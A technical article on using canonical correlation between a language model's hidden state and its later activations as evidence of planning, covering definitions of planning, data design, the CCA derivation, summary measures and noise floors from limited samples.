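# Canonical correlation between a model's hidden state and its later activations as evidence of predictive computation

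## The measurement and the claims it is used to support

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, is a statistical method for relating two sets of variables observed on the same cases. It finds a weighted combination of the variables in each set so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. Researchers who study neural networks use it mostly to compare two networks, or two layers of one network. They can also use it to compare a single network's internal state at one step of a text with its activity some steps later. Repeating the comparison for longer gaps gives a curve of correlation against gap length. If the correlation stays high over many steps, this can be read as evidence that the network computes ahead, meaning that some of its computation at one word is for use at later words.

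That conclusion can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Telling them apart requires some background on how a language model produces text.

### How earlier steps reach later ones

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are autoregressive transformers, which take the text so far and assign every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

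A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer and one step, where a step in a language model is one token position. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers after each layer at every token position. The hidden state at the last layer and last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

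At each layer, attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from the previous layer's hidden states at that position and earlier ones, and a second component then transforms the result. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes these two steps as a "read" followed by a "compute". Because a position cannot read from later positions, the hidden state at step 10 depends only on tokens 1 to 10.

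An earlier hidden state can affect a later one in two ways. Attention at the later position can use it directly, or the token it helped produce can become input for everything that follows. A state at the last layer can act only through the token, because there is no layer above to use it. Two states can also resemble each other without either influencing the other, because both positions draw on the same earlier words.

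A recurrent network computes its hidden state at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Any information it keeps from early text must pass through every state in between, whereas a late position in a transformer can attend directly to an early one.

### The measurement in words

The researcher runs the network over a large collection of texts and records the hidden state at some layer at step t. The researcher also records the activations at step t+k, where k is the offset, at the same layer or a different one. Each text, or each starting point within a text, gives one pair of vectors.

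CCA then weights each coordinate of the earlier and later vectors so that the two weighted sums are as correlated as possible across the pairs. The correlation between those sums is the first canonical correlation, a number between 0 and 1. CCA then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. A summary of these correlations, such as their average, gives one value for the offset k. Plotting this value for several offsets gives the offset curve.

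A network may hold the same information in one direction of its activation space at step t and in a different direction at step t+k. Comparing the two vectors coordinate by coordinate would miss this. CCA can detect it because its result is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the coordinates on either side, such as rotating or stretching them. The result also stays the same if the earlier and later sets are swapped, so it can't show whether the earlier state encodes a prediction of the later one or the later state retains information from the earlier one.

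Few published studies appear to compute exactly this curve. The closest is *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), in which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio ran language models built as LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, for 20 steps and used CCA to compare the hidden state at each step with the hidden state at the last. Even CCA found little similarity until late in the sequence, and they concluded that the hidden state changes in a non-linear way as new words arrive. They were studying similarity between states and drew no conclusion about planning. Most studies of planning measure dependence across offsets with methods other than canonical correlation.

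### Four claims about one couplet

Rhyme is a convenient test case because the first line of a couplet constrains the last word of the second. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a much-used example from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. The prompt contained the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

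In a couplet whose second line ends with the rhyme "rabbit", the earlier state is the hidden state at the line break, and the later activations are those at the end of the second line. The state at the line break may already have represented "rabbit", with the words in between leading up to it. Or the network may have produced a plausible line word by word and selected a rhyme only at the final position, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls improvisation. Either process could produce a high canonical correlation.

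People use such a correlation to support four different claims:

1. Dependence: the earlier and later states are statistically related.
2. Readable content: a linear formula applied to the earlier state recovers something about what comes later.
3. Preparation: the network computed that information for use at later steps.
4. Planning: the earlier state represents a later output, that output depends on it, and it also shapes the steps in between.

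Two hidden states are statistically dependent if knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Across many couplets, a shared subject is enough to make the state at the line break and the state at the last word dependent, because if the first line is about a vegetable garden, the second probably is too. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the autocorrelation of a transformer's activations (the average dot product between the activations at two positions) and traced its slow decay largely to features that stay encoded over long stretches of text, which does not require foresight. An older study, *Long-Short Range Context Neural Networks for Language Modeling* (2017), plotted a curve of the same general kind, the correlation of a network's hidden state with itself at distances of up to 3,000 steps, and treated slow decay as a sign of how well the network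 retains context.

To show that the state at a line break contains readable information about the coming rhyme, someone would have to fit a linear formula on many couplets and test it on new ones. Given only the state at the line break, the formula would have to predict the last word, or at least the rhyme, better than a guess from word frequencies. A genuine canonical correlation provides part of this evidence, since it identifies a combination of the earlier activations that predicts a combination of the later ones. But it doesn't show what the combination tracks, which might be the sound "-abbit" or might equally be the fact that the text is verse.

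Even if the result is correctly labelled, the state at the line break in this example may only carry the sound of "grab it", copied forward by attention. A formula fitted on many couplets can learn which words tend to follow that sound. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) raise this objection to their own probes, small models trained to predict the coming rhyme from hidden states. If the line break attended strongly to the earlier rhyme word, its state would contain rhyme information whether or not later computation used it.

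Preparation is a claim about why the information is there. In the couplet, it would mean that the network did some work at the line break, such as selecting "rabbit", that did not help to predict the next word, "His", and that training produced this work because it helps at the end of the line. This can happen because training adds up the prediction errors at all positions and, as Wu and colleagues point out, the correction for an error at a late position also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Training can therefore favour work that helps only later, which they call pre-caching. Alternatively, features computed for the present prediction may happen to help later as well, which they call breadcrumbs. An offset curve could look the same in either case.

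### What counts as planning

From here on, "planning" means representing a later output in advance, where that representation changes what the network produces before it gets there. In the couplet, the state at the line break would have to represent "rabbit", and the words "like a starving" would have to be there at least partly because of that representation. Only an intervention can show this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading to it.

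The definition follows Maar and colleagues, who split planning into two parts. Forward planning creates a representation of the goal at an earlier position, and backward planning uses that representation to generate the tokens before the goal. Nainani and colleagues turn a similar idea into a test on individual features, which are directions in the activations identified by an auxiliary network. A feature passes if it pushes the output towards some future token and if subtracting it from the activations has three effects: the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the future token changes, and the future token disappears. They exclude cases where the future token is already in the prompt, because the feature might then only reflect attention to that earlier occurrence.

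Ma and Rui instead call a hidden state a causally active planning site if replacing it with the state from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially moves the output towards that rhyme. Their definition sets no condition on the words between that state and the rhyme. A network that stored "rabbit" at the line break and used it only when the final word was due would therefore meet their criterion but fail the one that Nainani and colleagues use. It would also count as preparation rather than planning as defined here.

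Researchers also disagree about where a plan can be located. Maar and colleagues count a successful intervention on the last word of the first line as evidence of planning. Ma and Rui describe a model that keeps drawing on that word as conditioning on the rhyme word, and are more interested in a shift to the line break. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their main results. Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in models from one billion parameters upward, while Ma and Rui find an active site at the line break in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. The stricter choice of location seems better for judging a correlation, because altering the state at "grab it" is close to altering the prompt, and any network that rhymes should respond to that.

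The four claims require progressively more evidence, but a later claim does not always imply the one before it. Preparation can occur without planning, since a network may store an intermediate result for later use that is not itself a future output. The small transformers that Wu and colleagues trained on an artificial arithmetic task did this. Planning may also occur without preparation. If the representation of "rabbit" changes the next word, as Nainani and colleagues require, then it is relevant to predicting that word, and training might have produced it for that reason alone.

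### The meanings of "predictive computation"

"Predictive computation" can refer to what any of these four claims describes, and papers use it and related terms ("predictive", "lookahead", "planning horizon") for different ones. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026), which uses CCA, calls a direction predictive when a signal's past correlates with its future along that direction, so "predictive" there means only dependence.

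Other papers use the language of planning to describe results from fitted readouts. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports how well probes recover tokens up to eight steps ahead while a model writes out its reasoning. Accuracy generally falls with distance, a result the paper calls a "myopic planning horizon". *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) fits regressions from a model's internal vectors to the numbers it produces up to 172 tokens later, and treats a close fit as adherence to "latent plans". Both measurements show that later content can be recovered from an earlier state, but a fitted readout cannot establish whether the later output depends on that state.

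Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, though not consistently. They compress hidden states into discrete codes and estimate the mutual information between codes for the prompt and codes for later steps, which measures statistical dependence, linear or not. They state that they do not interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Yet they conclude from these estimates of dependence that language models "exhibit internal planning", to an extent that varies by task.

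By contrast, *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) scores a network by how poorly it predicts its own future hidden states, and takes a high error to mean that the network is doing non-trivial computation. By that standard, a canonical correlation that stays close to 1 across many offsets would suggest that the later steps added little that was new.

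## Collecting activation pairs and computing the correlations

Before computing any correlations, the researcher has to choose which layers to compare, whose text the network reads and which positions supply the pairs. The offset curve depends heavily on these choices, and each one changes what a high correlation could mean.

### Choosing the pairs

The simplest design takes the earlier and later activations from the same layer. In a transformer, the earlier state then cannot directly affect the later one, because attention reads from the layer below. A state at layer 20 can affect later positions only at layer 21 and above. To allow for a direct effect, the researcher has to take the later activations from a higher layer. This restriction does not apply to recurrent networks.

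Depth also affects what the earlier state is likely to hold. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) studied six-layer transformers and found that, from the bottom layers to the top, a left-to-right language model loses information about past tokens and gains information about the next one. The last layer is therefore probably a poor place to look for content about distant tokens. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* reports results for layers 15 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It is safer to fix the pair of layers in advance or choose it on separate data, because trying every pair in a 28-layer network would give 784 curves, and the highest would partly reflect chance.

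The text can be written by people or generated by the network. If people wrote it, the network's state at step t did not influence the token at t+k, so a correlation shows at most that the network encodes what an author was likely to write. If the states at t and t+k also come from the same layer, the earlier one cannot affect the later one, and any correlation between them comes from the words they both depend on.

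Text sampled from the network itself is better for testing a claim about planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on hidden states at the prompt to predict features of the response the model then gave, such as its length or the choice of a character in a story. But the program usually picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, and no hidden state can contain the result of a future draw. More randomness will tend to lower the correlation curve for that reason alone, so the sampling settings have to stay the same in every comparison.

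Pooling all positions gives the most pairs. A text of 100,000 tokens yields almost 100,000 pairs at an offset of 8, although neighbouring pairs overlap and carry much less information than independent ones would. Pooling also dilutes correlations that hold only at some positions. Suppose that some combination of activations predicts a later one perfectly at line breaks and not at all elsewhere, and that line breaks make up 5% of positions. If the variances are equal everywhere, the pooled correlation is 0.05.

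The alternative is to anchor t at an event where we have some reason to expect advance computation, such as the end of a line of verse. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) discusses a case in which a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", before it writes the "is" between them. Paragraph breaks are another candidate. Dong and colleagues cite a finding by Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) that tokens where the context shifts may encode information about the next paragraph.

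Anchoring reduces the amount of data, since each couplet supplies one pair. The same offset can also land on different parts of the line. For example, the eighth token after a line break may be the rhyme word in one couplet and the middle of the line in another. A researcher can anchor the later side at the rhyme word as well, but k then varies between couplets and the result is a single value instead of a curve.

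### Splitting, centring and reducing the data

CCA chooses weights that maximize the correlation, so the correlation on the data used to fit them is too high, sometimes by a lot. The usual remedy is to fit on some documents and score on others. Splitting individual pairs at random would not be enough, because steps 100 and 101 of one article have nearly the same context. If one lands in the training set and the other in the test set, weights that fit a quirk of that article will still score well. Verse should be split by poem, and probably also by rhyme if a few rhymes recur across many poems.

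The researcher estimates the means, principal components, whitening matrices and weights on the training documents only, then applies them unchanged to the test documents. The score is the ordinary correlation between each pair of weighted sums in the test documents. *Efficient Parametric SVD of Koopman Operator for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) follows this scheme with a score that falls if the training correlations do not recur in the test data, or if weighted sums from different pairs become correlated there. Choosing settings such as the number of components requires a further split within the training documents. *Kernel methods for detecting coherent structures in dynamical data* (2019) recommends cross-validation for such choices, with a score computed from the canonical correlations.

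Centring means subtracting each unit's mean activation from its activations. Without it, two unrelated units can look closely related just because their means are not zero. For example, two independent units, each with mean 3 and variance 1, have an uncentred correlation of 0.9, although their true correlation is 0. Some methods deliberately leave the data uncentred. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) does this and states that its singular values are therefore not centred canonical correlations.

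Subtracting one overall mean does not remove the effect of position when the pairs come from many positions. Transformers often encode a token's position, and step t+k always comes k tokens after step t, so any combination of activations that tracks position will correlate almost perfectly at every offset, whatever the text is about. Subtracting a separate mean for each position helps. Cagnetta and Acevedo show that this removes the positional signal entirely at the embedding layer of a network that adds a fixed vector for each position. Some of the signal may survive in higher layers, which can mix position with content.

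CCA also requires inverting the covariance matrix of each set of activations. For a model like GPT-J-6B, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, this is impossible with fewer than 4,097 pairs and unreliable with only slightly more. Most researchers therefore first reduce the data by principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses the activations as uncorrelated components, and keep only the components with the most variance. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, kept enough components to hold 99% of the variance, because they considered many of the dimensions noisy. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) kept 90%. Both choices rest on the assumption that low-variance components matter less, which may not be true of a component that carries over to later steps.

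A ridge penalty limits how far CCA can magnify a direction with little variance, without deleting the direction. The researcher adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the two covariance matrices before inverting them.

### Deriving the canonical correlations

Write x for the earlier activations and y for the later ones, after centring and reduction. Let Sxx be the covariance matrix of x, Syy that of y, and Sxy the matrix of covariances between each coordinate of x and each coordinate of y. With weights a on one side and b on the other, the two weighted sums are aᵀx and bᵀy. Their correlation is

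ρ = aᵀ Sxy b / √(aᵀ Sxx a × bᵀ Syy b)

We want the weights a and b that maximize ρ. The denominator makes this harder because changing the weights changes the variances of the sums as well as their covariance.

Whitening deals with this. Multiplying x by the matrix Sxx^(-1/2) gives new coordinates that each have variance 1 and do not correlate with one another, and Syy^(-1/2) does the same for y. Substituting a = Sxx^(-1/2) u and b = Syy^(-1/2) v, with u and v of length 1, makes the denominator equal to 1. What remains is

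ρ = uᵀ M v, where M = Sxx^(-1/2) Sxy Syy^(-1/2)

M holds the correlations between the whitened coordinates of the two sides. Its singular value decomposition is M = U D Vᵀ, where U and V each have orthonormal columns and D has the singular values on its diagonal, largest first. For unit vectors u and v, the product uᵀ M v is largest when u and v are the first columns of U and V. Its value is then the first singular value, which is the first canonical correlation. The second columns give the highest correlation among directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on, for as many pairs as the smaller side has dimensions.

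The researcher reverses the substitution to get the canonical directions aᵢ = Sxx^(-1/2) uᵢ and bᵢ = Syy^(-1/2) vᵢ, which are the weights for the actual activations. The first two weighted sums on the earlier side have covariance a₁ᵀ Sxx a₂ = u₁ᵀ u₂ = 0, so each new pair is uncorrelated with those before it.

The same algebra explains why linear changes of coordinates do not affect the correlations. If x is replaced with Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, the weighted sum aᵀx can still be formed by using the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀa. CCA therefore searches the same set of sums and finds the same best correlation. The result is the same whether a network stores a variable in one unit or spreads it over hundreds.

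This holds only for the full calculation. A PCA cut-off and a ridge penalty both treat directions differently according to their variance, and stretching the coordinates changes the variances.

Researchers in molecular dynamics, who simulate the motion of atoms, have long run this calculation under the name time-lagged CCA. *Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data* (2017) uses the same whitened matrix to relate a system's features at one time to its features after a fixed lag. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) applies it to the features of a molecule and describes it as a CCA "in time". The purpose there is to describe a molecule's long-term behaviour compactly. *Machine Learning for Molecular Dynamics on Long Timescales* (2018) mentions an ion channel in an electric field as one case, and researchers do not take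 a high correlation there as evidence that the channel predicts its future.

### An example with two units

Suppose a hidden state has only two units, with activations s+f and s−f, where s and f are independent. The variable s has variance 1 and changes slowly, so its autocorrelation at the offset of interest is 0.8, while that of f is 0.

When f has variance 1, each unit has variance 2. Each unit's covariance with itself at the offset is 0.8, all of it from s, so its correlation with itself there is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The two units are uncorrelated at any one step, so whitening just divides each by √2, and all four entries of M are 0.4. The singular values of M are 0.8 and 0. The first canonical direction weights the two units equally, so the f terms cancel in the sum (s+f) + (s−f) = 2s, and CCA recovers the full correlation of s, 0.8.

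If the variance of f is raised to 9, each unit has variance 10, and its correlation with itself drops to 0.08. Adding the two units still cancels f, so the canonical correlations are still 0.8 and 0, even though s now holds only 10% of the total variance. The dot-product measure that Cagnetta and Acevedo use would also give 0.4 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so a curve of their measure could lie near zero where a CCA curve is high.

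PCA separates s from f here, since one component is the sum of the units and the other is their difference. The difference contains only f, which has variance 9, so it accounts for 90% of the total variance. A researcher who keeps components up to 90% of the variance keeps only the difference, and the canonical correlation drops from 0.8 to 0. A 99% cut-off keeps both components, including the one that contains s.

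The example also contradicts *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), which states that no invertible linear transformation changes the scores from SVCCA, the variant of CCA that begins with a variance cut-off. Raising the variance of f from 1 to 9 is such a transformation. It replaces the first unit with twice itself minus the second, and the second with twice itself minus the first. At variance 1, each component holds half of the variance, so a 90% cut-off keeps both. After the transformation, it keeps only f. The claim is true as long as the cut-off retains the same subspace before and after the transformation, which it does not here.

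A ridge penalty distorts the result less. With f at variance 9 and λ = 2, the largest singular value of the penalised matrix falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the direction CCA finds is still the sum of the two units, and the correlation between the earlier and later sums is still 0.8. The researcher should therefore report the ordinary correlation between the fitted sums on the test documents, not the singular value.

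CCA would return 0.8 even if s held 1% of the variance or far less, because a canonical correlation measures how closely two linear combinations of activations match, not how much of the network's activity they account for. That share is worth reporting next to the correlation.

### Reducing many correlations to one value

With 100 components on each side, CCA returns 100 correlations at every offset, and plotting a curve requires reducing them to one number per offset. The top correlation is the most sensitive choice, but it is also the one that a single irrelevant variable, such as token position, can most easily dominate. The plain mean weights every pair equally. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) applies a variance cut-off, which *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) sets at 99%, and then averages the remaining correlations.

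Morcos and colleagues argued that the mean underestimates how similar two sets of activations are, because networks do not use all their dimensions. They proposed projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the canonical variables that account for more of the original activity. (A canonical variable is one of the weighted sums, here on the earlier side.) For each canonical variable hᵢ, scaled to unit length over the data, they add up the absolute values of its dot products with the activations zⱼ of every unit:

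wᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

They rescale these weights to sum to 1 and report the weighted average of the correlations. In the two-unit example with f at variance 9, each unit's dot products with s and f are in the ratio 1 to 3. So s gets a weight of 1/4, and the weighted average is 0.8/4, or 0.2.

| Figure reported for the two-unit example | f has variance 1 | f has variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each unit with itself | 0.4 | 0.08 |
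| Top canonical correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SVCCA with a 90% cut-off | 0.4 | 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The evidence for projection weighting comes partly from a simulation. Morcos and colleagues built two artificial networks of 200 units that shared between 20 and 199 signal dimensions, with noise in the rest, and compared them on 2,000 data points. As the number of shared dimensions decreased, the plain mean fell well below the true similarity, while projection weighting stayed largely accurate and SVCCA's accuracy was in between. But their noise had a lower magnitude than the signal, which they say is typical of neural networks. In the two-unit example, the noise has a higher magnitude than the signal, and projection weighting hides most of the correlation.

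Which case applies to a representation of a coming word is an empirical question. If such a representation accounts for little of the hidden state, projection weighting and a strict variance cut-off would both tend to miss it. It seems best to publish all the correlations at each offset and treat any single summary as secondary. Morcos and colleagues also point out that their measure is not symmetric, since the weights come from only one of the two sets of activations. Swapping the earlier and later activations changes the weights and can therefore change the value, but this difference is not evidence about which state influences the other.

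*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) summarizes the correlations by applying a Fisher z-transformation to each one and adding the results. The transformation stretches values close to 1, so a few correlations near 1 can dominate the total. For example, 0.8 becomes 1.10, while 0.99 becomes 2.65. The total also grows with the number of components, so it is comparable only between curves that use the same number.

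### Published uses

Before comparing LSTM states across steps, Morcos and colleagues tested CCA on a small, untrained recurrent network that received no input and only rotated its hidden state at each step. They ran it 1,000 times from random starting states and compared the state at each step with the final one. Cosine and Euclidean distance mostly showed no similarity. CCA showed the states to be equivalent at every step, because it is invariant to invertible linear maps and a rotation is one. The result held when they added a non-linear term, even one with 100 times the magnitude of the rotation. An offset curve can therefore stay at its maximum in a network that predicts nothing.

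They trained the LSTMs on two standard text datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They divided the sequence of tokens into blocks of 20 and pooled the hidden states at each position in a block. Comparing each of the first 19 positions with the last gives an offset curve running from 19 steps down to 1, not anchored to events in the text. With ordinary text, similarity rose only late in the block, so only short offsets gave much correlation.

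Correlations can fall at longer offsets even when the hidden state changes linearly, so low correlations don't establish the non-linear change that Morcos and colleagues inferred from them. If a network rotated its state and added each new input to it, the process would be linear, but the correlation would still fall as inputs accumulated. Morcos and colleagues partly addressed this by feeding the LSTMs the same input for 20 steps. The states were highly similar across steps when the repetition began early in the text, after only a few different words, but the CCA distance increased markedly when it began late. They concluded that the non-linearity depends on what the network has already read. The high similarity when the network had little new to process is the result most relevant to planning.

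Other well-known applications to language models do not vary the offset. Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA to follow an LSTM language model through training, comparing it with its own final state and with networks trained to predict grammatical and topic labels. They treated 0.64 as a practical ceiling because that was the approximate similarity between two language models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Similarity to networks trained on shuffled labels was above zero, and for topic it was higher than similarity to networks trained on the real labels. A value such as 0.5 should therefore be judged against reference values from the same set-up.

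Voita and colleagues applied projection-weighted CCA to transformers, using more than 100,000 tokens per comparison. They mostly compared adjacent layers, or different models, on the same tokens. They also measured influence between positions by preventing the other tokens in a sentence from attending to a chosen token at one layer, then using CCA to measure how much the other tokens' representations changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. Because this measurement involves an intervention, it comes closer to showing an effect than an offset curve does, but it does not track how the effect varies with distance.

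Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, used CCA on recurrent networks trained to solve mazes and play arcade-style games. After practice on one level, an agent's hidden state settled into a repeating cycle. They correlated the centre of each cycle with a map of the agent's route and found correlations above 0.7 in all of the first ten pairs. In a control with a random network constrained to choose the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the third pair. Their algorithm fits and scores on the same samples, although the control offers some protection against chance results. Because the map covers the whole route, the correlations do not distinguish where the agent has been from where it is going. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead used CCA to relate a Breakout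 agent's hidden activations to the ball's velocity and the number of bricks destroyed.

Studies that do look for planning in such agents use other methods. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained linear probes to predict an agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. The probes did slightly better than a baseline that saw only the current observation, and the paper rejected the idea that the agent plans by storing an action for each future step. Research on the chess network Leela, summarised in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), used probes and activation patching.

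Dynamic mode decomposition, a related technique, fits a linear rule for how a system moves from one step to the next. A few studies apply it to language. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) applies it from layer to layer, and cites two studies that applied it along a sequence of text embeddings.

No published study appears to have computed canonical correlations across offsets for a transformer language model or a game-playing agent, so there are no established values to compare new results with. Among transformer studies, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* probably has the closest design. It uses regression to predict later numbers from hidden states and plots the fit against the offset, then fixes the offset at eight tokens and tracks the fit through the output.

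## Correlation produced by too little data

CCA can return a high correlation for unrelated activations. With 100 components on each side and 1,000 independent samples, the top canonical correlation between two unrelated sets is close to 0.6. The correlation CCA returns for unrelated data is its noise floor. A researcher has to know the noise floor before interpreting an offset curve, because the floor can be higher than the correlations of interest.

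### Why CCA finds a match in noise

Over n independent samples, the correlation between two unrelated units is typically about 1/√n in size, or about 0.03 for 1,000 samples. CCA chooses 100 weights on each side to make the correlation as large as possible, so it adds together many of these small chance correlations.

The size of the effect follows from geometry. The values of one weighted sum on n samples form a vector in n-dimensional space. The weighted sums of p earlier components fill a p-dimensional subspace, and those of q later components fill a q-dimensional one. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, as Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) explain in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*. Two random lines in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the same space contain some directions that lie fairly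 close together.

A random q-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a fraction q/n of the squared length of any fixed vector. The earlier side has p perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared canonical correlations add up to pq/n on average. For independent Gaussian data with p ≤ q ≤ n, the mean over the p pairs is therefore

mean of ρ² = q/n

Centring uses up one sample, so n should strictly be n − 1, which rarely matters.

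### The null distribution

The null distribution is the spread of values that the procedure gives when the two sets are unrelated. Let a = p/n and b = q/n, with p no larger than q and a + b below 1. As n grows with a and b fixed, the histogram of squared correlations settles into a fixed shape, which *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) credits to Wachter's work of 1980. Its density at a squared correlation x is

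f(x) = √((x − λ₋)(λ₊ − x)) / (2πa x(1 − x))

between the limits λ₋ and λ₊, which are the squares of √(b(1 − a)) − √(a(1 − b)) and √(b(1 − a)) + √(a(1 − b)). Outside them the density is zero. The top canonical correlation approaches the upper limit:

ρ₁ ≈ √(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a))

With p = q = 100 and n = 1,000, both a and b are 0.1, so the formula gives 2√0.09 = 0.6. With n = 10,000 it gives about 0.2. The mean correlations in the table come from integrating the density.

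| Independent samples (100 components a side) | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Top correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 510 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The top value also varies little from one dataset to the next. Johnstone, in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008), proved how it fluctuates around the limit. For 1,000 samples, his result gives a value of about 0.59, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.01. Repeating the analysis on fresh texts would therefore give nearly the same number each time, so narrow error bars are not evidence that the correlation is real.

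The floor also does not depend on the data being Gaussian. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved the same limit for other distributions, as long as extreme values are rare enough. The covariances within each set of variables do not affect the floor either, so rescaling the activations does not lower it.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulate two unrelated sets of variables, one of 100 and one of 150, with 500 samples. Every true canonical correlation between the sets is zero, but under the limits above, the sample correlations should range from 0.12 to 0.86. They warn that when there are many variables, canonical correlations well above zero do not imply dependence.

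The simulation that Morcos and colleagues used to support projection weighting has the same ratio of units to data points as the worked example. When its two networks share only 20 of their 200 dimensions, the other 180 are independent noise and should have zero correlation. The formulas give those 180 a mean correlation of about 0.26, which raises the plain mean over all 200 from 0.10 to about 0.33, so most of the plain mean comes from the noise dimensions.

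If p + q exceeds n, some correlations equal exactly 1. The two subspaces must then overlap in at least p + q − n dimensions, just as two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space must share a line, and each shared dimension gives a perfect correlation. With all 4,096 activations of GPT-J-6B on each side and 8,000 pairs, at least 192 correlations would be perfect whatever the texts contained.

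Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved a more general version in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They showed that any similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every set of activations with at least as many independent dimensions as samples. Linear combinations of those dimensions can reproduce any pattern of values across the samples, so random activations match the other set in the comparison as well as a trained network's do.

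### Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples

These formulas assume independent samples, but activations often change slowly from one token to the next. *Assessing time series correlation significance* points out that the usual test overstates the significance of correlations in such data.

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would leave the same amount of chance variation in a correlation. For two unrelated series, the variance of the sample correlation is about 1/n times a sum over all lags, positive and negative, of the product of their autocorrelations. If each autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor per step, r₁ for one series and r₂ for the other, the sum is a geometric series and

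effective n = n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* lists Maurice Bartlett's 1935 correction for autocorrelation as one of the earliest. The correction multiplies the number of samples by (1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series. If both are 0.95, 10,000 tokens count as 10,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or roughly 510 independent samples.

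The formula for the top correlation gives 0.79 with 510 effective samples, compared with 0.20 with the raw token count. This is a rough guide because Bartlett's correction applies to a single pair of series. According to *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity*, a brain-imaging study, the correction is accurate only when the series are truly uncorrelated and the autocorrelation varies little across the brain. The components of a hidden state can change at very different rates. CCA can weight the slowest ones, which have the fewest effective samples, so the real floor may be higher than an estimate based on average autocorrelation.

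The assumption of a constant factor per step may also fail. Cagnetta and Acevedo found slow decay in a transformer's activations, which makes the sum over lags larger. If the autocorrelation falls more slowly than one over the square root of the lag, the sum keeps growing with the length of the text, and each extra token adds less information. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* instead estimates the autocorrelation at every lag from the data. The estimated variance can be negative, in which case the method uses 1/n, the value for independent samples.

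Collecting more documents is better than collecting longer ones. If a component stays constant throughout each document, 100 documents of 1,000 tokens provide 100,000 tokens but only 100 independent values of that component.

In 1941, Bartlett also published a test for how many canonical correlations are statistically significant. Morcos and colleagues considered averaging only the significant ones, but decided against it because the test takes a lot of computation. The test depends on the number of data points, so a researcher who enters the raw token count will find too many significant pairs.

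### Remedies and their costs

Scoring on held-out documents removes the upward bias, so unrelated activations score around zero. The test documents also need enough effective samples. At an autocorrelation of 0.95, 2,000 test tokens count as about 100 independent samples, and chance alone gives held-out correlations of around 0.1 in either direction. The researcher should also keep the canonical pairs in the order found in training, since picking the best of 100 held-out values reintroduces the selection effect.

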